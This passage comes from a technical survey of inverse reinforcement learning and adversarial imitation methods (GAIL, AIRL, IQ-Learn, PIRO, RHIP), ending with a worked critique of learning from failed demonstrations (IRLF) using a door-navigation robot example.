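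This produces both a reward network and a controller. The network can use the robot's raw state, so nobody has to design features, but its flexibility makes training unstable. With small batches, Finn and colleagues often saw the objective grow without limit. Because no sample in the batch resembled the demonstrations, the network could keep raising their reward without raising the estimate of Z. Finn and colleagues prevented this by adding demonstrations to the samples. They also penalised rewards that changed abruptly during a run or dropped sharply partway through a demonstration.

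They tested the method on a real two-armed robot, which had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds into a cup. People gave 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by moving the robot's arm. The new controllers succeeded in 100% of runs with the plate and 84.7% with the almonds, compared with 0% and 10% for an earlier method that drew its samples from a fixed distribution. A hand-written reward for the plate task made the robot so forceful that it cracked a plate.

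The learned rewards were less reliable than the controllers. When Finn and colleagues fixed the learned reward and trained a new controller on it, success stayed at 100% for the plate task but fell to 34% for pouring the almonds. The better pouring controller had practised with the new cup positions while the reward was still changing. For hard tasks like pouring, they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the reward.

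### Telling the learner from the expert

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why a learner should infer a reward that may later be discarded. Their answer used the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair. They proved that maximum causal entropy IRL followed by reinforcement learning produces a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, so a learner can aim for that match directly. Matching feature expectations is a weaker requirement, because only the averages of a few chosen quantities have to agree. Matching the recordings exactly would be too strict, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from a small set of recordings.

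Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a discriminator to measure how closely the learner matches the demonstrations. The discriminator is a network that estimates D(s, a), the probability that a state-action pair comes from the demonstrations rather than from the learner. In each round, the learner carries out some runs, the discriminator trains on those runs and the demonstrations, and the policy takes a limited step of reinforcement learning with −ln(1 − D) as its reward. At the end, the developer keeps the policy.

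Suppose the learner starts by choosing each route from A half the time, while the demonstrator chose the long route in 90% of runs. The best possible discriminator gives D = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 for the first move of the long route and D = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 for the first move of the short route. The rewards are 1.03 and 0.18, so the learner shifts towards the long route. Once it also chooses that route 90% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for both moves.

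*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that the discriminator ends at 0.5 in all cases. A fully trained discriminator therefore scores the routes equally and can't help the robot plan from B. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) accordingly describes GAIL as learning a measure of how similar two policies are instead of the reward that the expert optimised.

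Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with experts they had trained on the true reward. On the humanoid, the hardest task, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. On four other walking and running tasks, cloning performed satisfactorily once it had enough demonstrations. On Reacher, where a simple arm moves to a target, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. The clones trained on only 70% of each dataset because Ho and Ermon held out the other 30% to decide when to stop training, which matters when there are few demonstrations.

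GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the simulator. Ho and Ermon report that it needed about as much interaction as training the experts on the true reward. They suggest starting from a policy trained by behaviour cloning to reduce this.

### Reading a reward off the discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine changed the form of the discriminator in 2018 so that a reward would remain at the end. In their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the discriminator is

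D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)).

The learner's probability π is known, so only f has to be learned. The policy's reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which equals f − ln π. Training follows the same order as in GAIL.

At A, the best f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's own probabilities, ln 0.9 for the long route and ln 0.1 for the short one. D still ends at 0.5, but f differs by ln 9 ≈ 2.20 between the routes, the same difference as in maximum entropy IRL. The same ambiguity about B also remains.

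This f describes how good an action is compared with the alternatives, which depends on where the action leads as well as on what it earns. AIRL therefore splits it into

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is the reward to keep and h absorbs the part that reflects only how promising the present and next states are. Making g depend on the state alone removes some of the ambiguity, though how well such rewards transfer to new environments is a separate question.

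Both methods can be unstable because improving the policy makes the discriminator out of date, and improving the discriminator changes the reward that the policy is trained to maximize. If the discriminator can separate the two sets of runs almost perfectly, its output also gives little indication of which small changes to the policy would help. The sign of the reward can matter too, because GAIL's −ln(1 − D) is always positive. Even a perfect copy of the door demonstrator would receive 0.69 per step and could increase its total reward by taking longer to reach the door.

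### Learning values first

IQ-Learn, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not need the second network. It learns Q(s, a), the soft value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. The soft Bellman equations then give the value V of each state, the policy and the reward. The reward is Q(s, a) minus the discounted average V of the next state. The policy is always soft-optimal for this reward, so there is no inner reinforcement learning problem to solve.

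Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rewrote the objective in a form that shows its relation to behaviour cloning. For each recorded pair, when the next state s′ is certain, the loss is

−ln π(a | s) + λ(V(s) + ln π(a | s) − γV(s′))².

The first term is the cloning loss. The bracketed expression is the implied reward, up to a scale factor, and λ sets how strongly the method keeps this reward small. With λ = 0, only the cloning loss remains.

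The second term connects each choice to what comes later. If the language model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and then "blue" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero when V is 0.92 before "is" and 0.69 after it, assuming no discount and a value of 0 at the end of the text. For another recorded continuation of the same prompt with a total probability of 0.1, the penalty is zero only if the starting value is 2.30. The prompt can have only one value, so training has to adjust the probabilities of whole continuations together, whereas behaviour cloning treats every token as a separate prediction.

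This version can train on recordings alone. A pretrained language model fixes only the differences between the Q-values in a state, so their overall level may be badly wrong at first. This could cause trouble, but Wulfmeier and colleagues needed no special correction for it. Bajgar and colleagues derive rewards from values in the same way in their Bayesian method, which they also trained on raw images from two Atari games.

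### Limiting how far the reward moves

Even without a discriminator, a large change to the reward can make the learned policy match the demonstrations less closely. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) showed that several non-adversarial methods, including IQ-Learn, all raise the likelihood of the expert's actions in some way. To keep the match from getting worse, they then looked for reward updates that could never lower this likelihood.

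Let ε be the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. Chen and colleagues proved that the new likelihood is at least an estimate based on the old policy minus Cε, where C is a constant. Choosing the reward that maximises this lower bound can't reduce the likelihood if the learner finds the exact best policy for every reward.

The guarantee is weak because the penalty outweighs any possible improvement in the estimate. Changing the reward by ε can raise the estimate by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 200ε for a discount factor of 0.99. With two actions, the penalty Cε is more than 40,000ε. The bound is therefore always highest at the old reward, so a learner that maximized it would never change the reward.

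The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with a much smaller number and so loses the guarantee. It alternates several rounds of policy training with several small steps on the reward. If the reward has changed by more than a chosen target, the penalty on change grows for the next update, and if it has changed by much less, the penalty shrinks.

The table shows average scores over five training runs. Each method had one demonstration per task, except on the pen task, where it had ten. Maximum-likelihood IRL, an earlier method, alternates one policy update with one reward update and has no such limit on movement.

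| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | AIRL | Maximum-likelihood IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 1,632 | 997 | 991 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 418 | 508 | 281 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker | 5,525 | 384 | 4,158 | 73 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 1,034 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| HalfCheetah | 12,266 | 221 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 11,873 | 12,587 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 1,063 | 44 | −9 | −594 | −251 | 254 |

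With so little data, the two reward-learning methods on the right did far better than cloning on all five locomotion tasks. GAIL and AIRL often did not, and cloning beat both on Ant. GAIL's humanoid score is also far below the perfect imitation that Ho and Ermon reported. Chen and colleagues changed only the batch size and the amount of training from each competing method's original settings, so some of the low scores may reflect poor tuning. Sensitivity to tuning is a practical drawback of adversarial training. PIRO was more stable but slower, taking 96 to 178 seconds per iteration compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL.

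### Route choice in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million routes and kept another 10 million for evaluation. The routes came from two weeks of anonymised trips. The road network had about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and each action was a turn from one stretch to the next. The reward depended on properties such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit.

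Every destination is a separate planning problem, and for each one maximum entropy IRL has to pass values back across the whole network, one road at a time. It can also break down when rewards are close to zero. Suppose a driver can circle either of two blocks on the way, for a reward of −0.1 per lap. There are 2^n ways to drive n laps, each with an exp(reward) of about 0.9^n. Their sum grows roughly as 1.8^n, so the normalizing constant Z is infinite.

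The new method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), first uses an ordinary shortest-path algorithm to find the best route from every point. It then applies the soft Bellman equations for only H steps. In effect, it assumes that drivers weigh up all the alternatives for the next H roads and take the best route after that. An unlimited H gives maximum entropy IRL, and H = 0 gives maximum-margin planning. H = 10 worked best, and was also 70% faster to train than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions with separate reward models, and merged stretches of road that offered no choice. Even so, the final model took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over a large cluster.

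They compared the methods in nine cities by the share of trips for which the highest-reward route matched the real one exactly.

| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| RHIP, separate weight for each connection | 49.3% | 54.1% |
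| RHIP, network and separate weights | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, network and separate weights | 50.1% | 54.9% |

Worldwide, exact matches for cars rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%. The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference, and Barnes and colleagues used an unusually lenient threshold for statistical significance (a p-value below 0.122). The form of the reward mattered much more, especially the 360 million separate weights. Some of these weights improve routes by correcting errors in the map and don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive adjustment that cancelled the penalty.

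The trips also came from people who were using the app's navigation, so the routes it already suggested probably influenced what they did.

Barnes and colleagues compared RHIP with hand-tuned rewards and other IRL methods, but not with direct copying. They argue that a reward is worth learning because it can be reused. A policy or value function depends on the destination, so a table of them would need an entry for every pair of places, about 4 × 10^16 in this network. A road's reward is the same for every destination, so a company can calculate it once, store it and plan routes with a standard route-finding program.

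### Fine-tuning language models

A discriminator can also learn a reward from written answers. Sun and van der Schaar describe training one to distinguish people's answers from the model's own, then scoring complete answers with ln D − ln(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer. A developer can use this score, which a cloned model alone doesn't provide, to pick the best of several candidates without further training.

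Wulfmeier and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning, with GAIL and IQ-Learn. They used T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion weights and PaLM 2 models, all small by today's standards. The tasks were school mathematics, two kinds of summarisation and English-to-German translation.

GAIL was difficult to train. With T5, it had to start from a model that had already had ordinary fine-tuning, and with PaLM 2 it was very hard to stabilise. A language model can end its text at any point, so negative rewards train it to stop immediately. Positive rewards often made it write until it reached the length limit. Mixing in the cloning loss helped with summaries.

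IQ-Learn was more practical. Trained on recordings alone, it gave slightly better answers than ordinary fine-tuning and clearly more varied ones. For translation, the test score rose from 32.3 to 34.6 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, at the λ that did best on separate validation data. Gains were larger for tasks with longer answers and for smaller datasets. On the smallest sets of summaries, ordinary fine-tuning got worse as training went on, while IQ-Learn did not. With PaLM 2, however, ordinary fine-tuning still offered some of the best trade-offs between quality and variety at lower levels of accuracy. For the largest T5 model, an IQ-Learn update took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.03 for ordinary fine-tuning.

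Practising on its own text made the model's answers more varied but hardly improved their accuracy. Generating the text took longer than updating the model. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that practice helps less here than in robotics because a model that only adds tokens can't return to the state before a mistake. They tested the idea in a small artificial task with occasional slips. Practice raised the learner's success rate by more than 11% when it could go back after a slip, but when it couldn't, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

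Training the model partly on its own text did matter for the reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues trained a model with IQ-Learn on data that was 10% the model's own text, then compared the total reward of new answers with standard quality scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.64 for one kind of summary, 0.43 for translation and 0.17 for mathematics. Rewards calculated the same way from an ordinary fine-tuned model had correlations close to zero. Mathematics probably did worst because its score depends only on the final number, while the total reward includes every token of the working.

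## Adding failed attempts: the method of Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson

The ten successful runs from A determine only one combination of the door robot's two reward weights, and a faster algorithm can't recover information that the recordings lack. Failed runs can provide more evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) introduced a method of the same name, IRLF, which extends maximum causal entropy IRL to learn from successful and failed runs together.

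Failures are often easy to collect. People who are learning to drive produce both good and bad runs, and anyone can label a drive as a success or a failure, even if they can't write down a reward for driving. Where experts are scarce, a non-expert can demonstrate many ways to fail in a safe simulator. Earlier IRL methods treated such runs as noise and filtered them out. In other work on robot learning, Grollman and Billard (*Donut as I do*, 2011) had already treated a person's failed demonstration as an example of what not to do, and examined two methods that deliberately avoid repeating the mistake.

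### What a failed run leaves open

A learner can sensibly try to match the features of a successful run, even if that run isn't optimal, but it is much less clear what the learner should do with a failed run. Suppose the robot starts at B, takes the short route and brushes past the person. One of its three steps is a mistake, but the other two bring it closer to the door. In another run with the same "failed" label, the robot might follow the person around and never reach the door.

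A learner that avoided everything in the first run would also avoid reaching the door, while one that assumed a single fault would have to guess which feature was to blame. Shiarlis and colleagues wanted one method that works in both cases without anyone marking the faults.

Let m_D be the average features of the successful runs and m_F those of the failed runs. Let μ_D be the learner's feature expectations when it starts from the successful runs' starting states, and μ_F its feature expectations when it starts from the failed runs' starting states. The successes from A average 0.1 steps beside the person and 4.8 steps in total, so m_D is (0.1, 4.8). For failures that take the short route from B, m_F is (1, 3).

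### Two formulations that they rejected

The learner should match m_D and stay away from m_F. The most direct way to write the second demand is as a constraint on every feature k,

|m_F,k − μ_F,k| > α_k,

with the sum of the α_k added to the entropy that the method maximises. Shiarlis and colleagues rejected this because the constraint is not linear, and attempts to make it linear soon become complicated and hard to interpret. The absolute value is the source of the trouble. A policy can satisfy the constraint by having more of the feature than the failures or by having less of it, and a linear version has to settle on one side for each feature. Twenty features give about a million combinations of sides.

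Their second attempt drops the constraint and adds a bonus to the objective:

maximise H(π) + Σ θ_k (μ_F,k − m_F,k).

H(π) is the causal entropy of the policy, and θ_k sets how much a difference in feature k counts. The learner has to choose θ and the policy together, so it must recalculate μ_F every time the planner changes the policy, which takes a lot of computation. The objective as written also has no upper limit, because if the learner differs even slightly from the failures in any feature, scaling up θ increases the bonus by the same factor.

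### The formulation they adopted

The final version gives the differences a name, z, and charges for large values of θ:

maximise H(π) + Σ θ_k z_k − (λ/2) Σ θ_k²

subject to μ_D = m_D and μ_F − m_F = z.

The learned policy must match the successful demonstrations and gets only a bonus for differing from the failed ones, so the successes take priority when the two conflict. The larger the constant λ, the less the failures influence the result.

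As in maximum causal entropy IRL, the multipliers act as reward weights. The matching constraint gives w_D, and the definition of z gives w_F. Setting the derivatives with respect to z and θ to zero gives θ = w_F and z = λw_F. The policy then follows from the usual soft Bellman equations, with (w_D + w_F) · φ as the reward, where φ is the list of features. (The combined objective that Shiarlis and colleagues print after this substitution leaves out the term Σ θ_k z_k. The gradients they go on to use are correct.)

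### The algorithm

The published algorithm runs as follows.

1. Average the features of the successful runs to get m_D, and those of the failed runs to get m_F.
2. Count how often each set of runs starts in each state.
3. Set w_F to zero and w_D to random values.
4. Calculate the reward (w_D + w_F) · φ for every state and action.
5. Solve the soft Bellman equations for that reward to get the policy.
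6. Run the policy forwards from the starting states of the successes to get μ_D, and from those of the failures to get μ_F.
7. Take a gradient step on the success weights: w_D ← w_D − α(μ_D − m_D).
8. Replace the failure weights outright: w_F ← (μ_F − m_F)/λ.
9. If λ is still above its floor, multiply it by a factor slightly below 1. Return to step 4 until the weights settle.

Compared with ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, the failures add only a second forward pass and a subtraction to each round.

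Step 7 reduces any difference from the successes, as in ordinary IRL, but step 8 widens any existing difference from the failures, in either direction. For example, if the learner spends more time beside the person than the failed runs did, step 8 makes the failure weight positive, which encourages the learner to spend even more time there.

Shiarlis and colleagues argue that this handles partial failures. Suppose the failed runs resemble the successful ones in one feature and differ in another. Step 7 brings the learner closer to the successes, and therefore also closer to the failures in the shared feature, so step 8 gives that feature a small weight and the other a large one. The argument covers faults that stand out in an otherwise good run, but not harmless differences, because step 8 treats any difference from the failures as something to increase.

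Step 8 can also make training unstable, because the failure weights can jump while the success weights move only a little in each round, and both affect the same policy. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a large λ, which makes the algorithm almost ignore the failures at first, and lower it gradually. If λ starts at 10 and is multiplied by 0.9 each round, it falls to about 1 in 22 rounds. Osa and colleagues explain the schedule as finding good weights for the successes first and then turning to the failures. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same objective with a neural network as the reward, and also lowers λ during training.

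### Whether the problem stays convex

In the abstract in the University of Oxford's records, Shiarlis and colleagues say their formulation accommodates both types of demonstration "while remaining convex", a phrase missing from the copy of the paper on the department's website. A convex problem has no second-best peaks where a method that keeps improving its answer could get stuck.

The claim is easier to test after eliminating θ and z, a step that the paper does not take. For any given z, the best θ is z/λ, and substituting it turns the bonus into a squared distance:

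maximise H(π) + ‖μ_F − m_F‖² / (2λ), subject to μ_D = m_D.

Without the second term, this is maximum causal entropy IRL. Whether even that problem is convex depends on how the policy is written. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the probability of each action in each state and note that the problem is not convex in general. The chance of reaching a later state depends on the product of earlier action probabilities, so the feature expectations are not linear in those probabilities. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, instead use the probability of a whole sequence of actions, with each action depending only on what has happened so far. The problem is then convex, because the constraints are linear and the entropy is concave in these variables.

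The squared distance curves upwards even in the better variables, so it would be easy to minimise, but IRLF maximises it. The sum of the two terms is certain to curve downwards only if λ is large enough for the entropy to dominate.

The choice at B shows how large that is. Let q be the probability of the detour, and suppose that all the failures took the short route. The learner differs from them by −q steps beside the person and 4q steps in total, and the squares add up to 17q². Counting the entropy of this choice in full, the part of the objective that depends on q is

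−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + 17q²/(2λ).

Its second derivative is −1/(q(1 − q)) + 17/λ. The first term is at most −4, at q = 0.5, so the curve bends downwards everywhere only if λ is at least 4.25. The problem is therefore convex at λ = 10 but not at λ = 1.

With these failures the curve still has a single peak at λ = 1, so the loss of convexity does no harm. The outcome is worse if five failures took the short route and five took the detour, which could happen if the detours failed for a reason that neither feature measures, such as moving too fast. The average failure then lies halfway between the two routes, and the learner can move away from it by favouring either one. At λ = 1, the objective is 0.69 when the robot takes each route half the time. It reaches 2.13 at two peaks, one where the robot takes the detour in 99.98% of runs and one where it does so in 0.02%, so the objective does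 not favour the safer peak.

The paper's derivation sets the derivatives with respect to z and θ to zero and mistakenly treats the result as a maximum. The objective contains the term (θ − w_F)z, which grows without limit as z increases if θ is even slightly above w_F. The point where the derivatives vanish is a saddle, so the usual guarantee that solving for the multipliers also solves the original problem does not apply. The closed form for w_F still makes sense as an update because it gives the best θ for the current policy.

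A learner can move away from bad examples and keep a convex problem if it measures distance differently. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, compare how often the learner, the good runs and the bad runs visit each state-action pair. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and minimise

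KL(learner ‖ good) − α KL(learner ‖ bad).

Each divergence contains the same curved term, Σ d ln d, where d is the learner's distribution, and everything else is linear in d. The curved part that remains after the subtraction is (1 − α) Σ d ln d, so the objective is convex as long as the bad runs count no more than the good ones (α ≤ 1). Hoang and colleagues note that this condition may not be enough for other measures of divergence. In IRLF, only the entropy can cancel the curvature that the squared distance adds, and the safe range of λ depends on the features and the task.

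### When failures cannot change the answer

The formulation has a second consequence that the paper also omits. Failures don't change the result if the failed runs start in the same states as the successful ones, in the same proportions, and the learner measures the same features in both. In that case μ_F and μ_D are the same quantity, which the matching constraint requires to equal m_D. The distance from the failures is then ‖m_D − m_F‖ for every policy that the constraint allows. Since the bonus for this distance is the same for all of them, it can't affect which one is best, and the answer is the policy that maximum causal entropy IRL would have found without the failures.

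Ten failures that take the short route from A show how the weights cancel. Their average is (1, 3), so once the learner matches the successes, it differs from the failures by (−0.9, 1.8). At λ = 1, these are also the failure weights. The success weights end up at (0.46, −0.92), so the total is (−0.44, 0.88), the same as without any failures. In general, such failures leave the total unchanged if the weights start at zero and the map allows every recorded run, so they don't help the robot choose a route from B either.

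The algorithm may also fail to reach that answer. A small rise in the probability of the long route at A increases w_F in the next round, which raises the probability again. Near the solution, each rise of one percentage point produces a further rise of 0.45/λ points. Below λ = 0.45, the rises grow from round to round until the gradient on w_D reverses them, and then the falls grow in the same way. At λ = 0.2 with a step size of 1, the share of long routes swings between almost 0% and almost 100% and never settles. Below the same threshold of 0.45, the squared distance also outweighs the entropy at the solution. Lowering λ gradually postpones the swings but can't prevent them if its minimum is too low.

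If failures do improve the result, their influence has to come from one of the places where these assumptions break down:

- The failures start in different states, or start in the same states in different proportions.
- The learner measures different features in the failures, which the method allows.
- The learner can't match the averages exactly, perhaps because the failures come from a simulator that behaves differently from the learner's map.
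- Training stops before the weights have settled, or λ is too low for them to settle.

In the paper's main simulated navigation experiment, the successful and failed demonstrations appear to have the same starting states and features. Any advantage from adding the failures would then have to come from how training proceeds rather than from a better optimum.

Failures add information most naturally when they start from different states than the successes, but the algorithm then no longer solves the stated problem exactly. Shiarlis and colleagues derive the policy by factoring the probability of reaching a state out of the two reward terms, which is correct only if both sets of runs start in the same way. If the successes all start at A and the failures at B, the matching constraint does not restrict the robot's choice at B, and an exact solution would ignore w_D there. If the choice at B counts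 fully towards the entropy, that solution would choose between the routes from B at random without the failures, and take the detour 79% of the time with them at λ = 10.

The algorithm applies w_D + w_F everywhere instead. This lets the successes at A inform the choice at B, as they do in ordinary IRL, which is probably what a designer wants. But justifying it requires assuming that a single reward applies in every state, and the optimisation problem doesn't include that assumption.

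### Ten failures from B

The door robot can now learn from its ten successes at A and ten failures that took the short route from B. Suppose that all the weights start at zero and that the only routes from B are the short one and the detour.

The failures differ from the learner by (−q, 4q), so the failure weights are (−q/λ, 4q/λ). Every gradient step on w_D is a multiple of (−1, 2), the difference between the two routes at A, so w_D has the form (−c, 2c). The successes still require total weights with 2·w_step − w_near = 2.20, which becomes

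5c + 9q/λ = 2.20.

The log-odds of taking the detour, 4·w_step − w_near, are then 3.96 + 0.8q/λ. The table lists the resulting weights, nearness first and steps second.

| | Success weights | Failure weights | Total weights | Long route at A | Detour at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | (−0.44, 0.88) | (0, 0) | (−0.44, 0.88) | 90% | 98.1% |
| λ = 10 | (−0.26, 0.53) | (−0.10, 0.39) | (−0.36, 0.92) | 90% | 98.3% |
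| λ = 1 | (1.35, −2.69) | (−0.99, 3.97) | (0.35, 1.28) | 90% | 99.1% |

At B, the robot now passes the person in 0.9% of runs instead of 1.9%, so its behaviour has improved. But at λ = 1 the reward for being near the person has become positive. The robot avoids the short route only because the reward for walking is even larger.

The failures were short as well as too close to the person. Compared with the detour, they had one more step beside the person and four fewer steps in total, and step 8 increases both differences. It lowers the weight on nearness by 0.99 and raises the weight on steps by 3.97. At A, these changes alone would raise the log-odds of the long route by 8.9, far above the 2.20 that the successes require. The success weights therefore have to lower the log-odds by 6.7, which adds 1.35 to the weight on nearness, more than the 0.99 that the failures removed. The total weight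 on nearness turns positive once λ falls below about 1.8.

The weights also depend on the units, and would change if the designer measured the route in metres. The difference in steps is four times the difference in nearness only because the designer counted steps. Shiarlis and colleagues used features that are either 0 or 1 in their navigation tasks. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since a feature can still add up to a larger total over a long run than over a short one.

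The calculation also shows how the starting λ affects training. If λ starts at 1 and the step size for w_D is 1, the first round raises the probability of taking the long route at A from 50% to 99.8%, and it is still about 93% after twenty rounds. If λ starts at 10, the first round raises it to 92%, close to the 90% in the recordings.

### Which failures to record

A positive weight on nearness does little damage as long as the only long route from B avoids the person. Suppose the map also includes a third route from B that takes seven steps, like the detour, but passes the person once. Trained only on the successes at A, the robot takes this route in 39% of runs, because the learned weights reward walking and only mildly penalise nearness. The table shows how adding ten failures from B changes that figure at λ = 1.

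| Ten failures at B | w_near | w_step | Detour | Long route past the person | Short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None recorded | −0.44 | 0.88 | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Short route | 0.93 | 1.56 | 28% | 72% | 0.1% |
| Long route past the person | −1.06 | 0.57 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| Short route, compared on nearness only | −1.01 | 0.59 | 72% | 26% | 2% |

Recording the short failures makes the robot pass the person in 72% of runs instead of 40%, although every recorded failure passed the person. Recording failures as long as the detour lowers the figure to 28%, because these runs differ from the detour only in the step beside the person.

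The most useful failures therefore resemble good behaviour except for the fault. They should also start somewhere that the successes don't cover, since failures from A would have changed nothing. Accidental failures often differ from good behaviour in other ways too. A collision usually ends the run, so these runs tend to be short, and a learner can treat their length as part of the fault. Someone who fails on purpose in a simulator can control this by driving the robot to the door at a normal pace, along a route of normal length, but passing too close to the person on the way.

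If the only failures available are short, the designer can compare them with the learner on fewer features. IRLF allows a separate feature set for the failures. Shiarlis and colleagues suggested using it to describe failures in more detail, but left this for future work. The designer can also use it to leave out features unrelated to the fault. In the last row of the table, the failures are the same short runs, but step 8 uses only the steps beside the person, and the result is almost as good as with the long failures. However, the designer has to know which feature was at fault, and IRLF was meant to remove the need for that knowledge.

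Even after well-chosen failures, the robot still has a reward for walking, because none of them shows that extra steps should be penalized. Successful runs from B would show this directly, as five detours in ten did in the earlier calculation. If an expert can demonstrate the task from B, those runs are more useful than failures from B.

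## How well learning from failures has worked

Shiarlis and colleagues compared IRLF with ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL on two simulated tasks and on data from a real robot. They published the results as curves without a table of values, so readers can see which method did better but can only estimate by how much.

### Good and bad demonstrators on a grid

In the main simulated task, a robot on a grid had to reach a target while an obstacle moved across the grid in a straight line. The robot could move in four directions or stay still. Twenty yes-or-no features described the positions of the target and the obstacle relative to the robot.

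Shiarlis and colleagues created artificial demonstrations. They wrote one reward function for a good demonstrator and another for a bad one, then calculated how each would behave from five starting states. Each method learned for 60 rounds, and they repeated the experiment 20 times. They scored the learned policies on both rewards from new starting states. A good policy earns a lot of the good demonstrator's reward and little of the bad one's.

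| Scenario | Good demonstrator's aim | Bad demonstrator's aim | IRLF compared with ordinary IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting | reach the target, avoid the obstacle | hit the obstacle | higher on the good reward, similar on the bad one |
| Overlapping | reach the target, avoid the obstacle | hit the obstacle and reach the target | higher on the good reward, despite the shared aim |
| Complementary | reach the target | hit the obstacle | better on both |

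In the overlapping scenario, a robot that reaches the target quickly also earns some of the bad reward. The robot trained with IRLF still headed for the target, which is consistent with the priority IRLF gives to successes. Failures can contribute most in the complementary scenario, because the good demonstrator ignores the obstacle and only the failures show that it matters. Gradually lowering λ made training steadier in all three scenarios, but slower in the contrasting and complementary ones. In the overlapping scenario, training was faster at first, but performance levelled off slightly lower.

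To test whether failures are useful only when successes are scarce, Shiarlis and colleagues repeated the contrasting scenario with successes from 5, 50, 200 and 2,000 starting states, keeping the failures at 5. IRLF kept its advantage in every case.

This lead may come from faster training rather than from extra information. The good demonstrator followed exactly the rule that maximum causal entropy IRL assumes, and its reward was built from the same features. With 2,000 starting states, ordinary IRL should therefore end up copying the demonstrator almost perfectly. If it was still behind after 60 rounds, it had probably not finished learning. The same doubt applies to the learned rewards that Shiarlis and colleagues plotted for a stationary obstacle. IRLF gave the obstacle and its surroundings a low reward, while ordinary IRL gave them about the same reward as the empty cells nearby.

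The factory problem, a standard planning benchmark, has 512 states and 10 actions. An agent must clean, shape, paint and join two parts, and some operations can fail by chance. The good demonstrator's reward gave the most weight to joining the parts (0.4), while the bad demonstrator's reward penalised joining them (−2) and favoured a clean first part (1). Over 15 runs of 30 rounds, IRLF came close to the good demonstrator's score and did better than ordinary IRL on both rewards.

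### Recordings from a robot, but no test on one

In the third experiment, an expert drove a telepresence robot, which lets a distant person move around and talk to people through a screen. In each of 47 runs, the expert approached someone to talk to while politely avoiding another person standing or walking nearby. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robot and the people in a 5-by-5-metre area. For safety, the 59 failures came from a simulator, in which a driver deliberately ran into people, followed them or stopped right next to them. The resulting model had 837,808 states and 1,401 features.

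Nobody knows the true reward for polite driving, so Shiarlis and colleagues had nothing to score a learned policy against. They ran ordinary IRL separately on the successes and the failures, and treated the two inferred rewards as the true ones. They then used these rewards to generate new good and bad demonstrations, and both methods learned from those. Over six runs, IRLF scored substantially higher than the other method on the good reward and about the same on the bad one.

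This shows that IRLF can handle a problem of realistic size, but the test was easier than learning from people. The generated demonstrations followed the maximum entropy rule and depended only on the 1,401 features, while a human driver's demonstrations may do neither. If the initial IRL step inferred the expert's reward incorrectly, a learner could also score well by reproducing that error. Shiarlis and colleagues left tests of a learned policy on a robot for future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would find the robot more polite or whether it would bump into fewer of them.

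### Grasps that go wrong at the end

Later researchers have given different answers about which part of a failed run a learner should avoid. Xie, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observed that a failed grasp usually differs from a good one only in its last few steps, when the fingers close slightly off a stable position. They collected 120 attempts per object from people controlling a simulated robot in virtual reality. They used a physics engine to determine which grasps succeeded, and counted 87 successes on a block and 76 on a mug.

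Their method extends Bayesian IRL. It treats the actions in all runs, including failed ones, as evidence of what the demonstrator valued, because most of those actions were sound. A further term raises the probability of reward functions whose best policy resembles the successes more than the failures.

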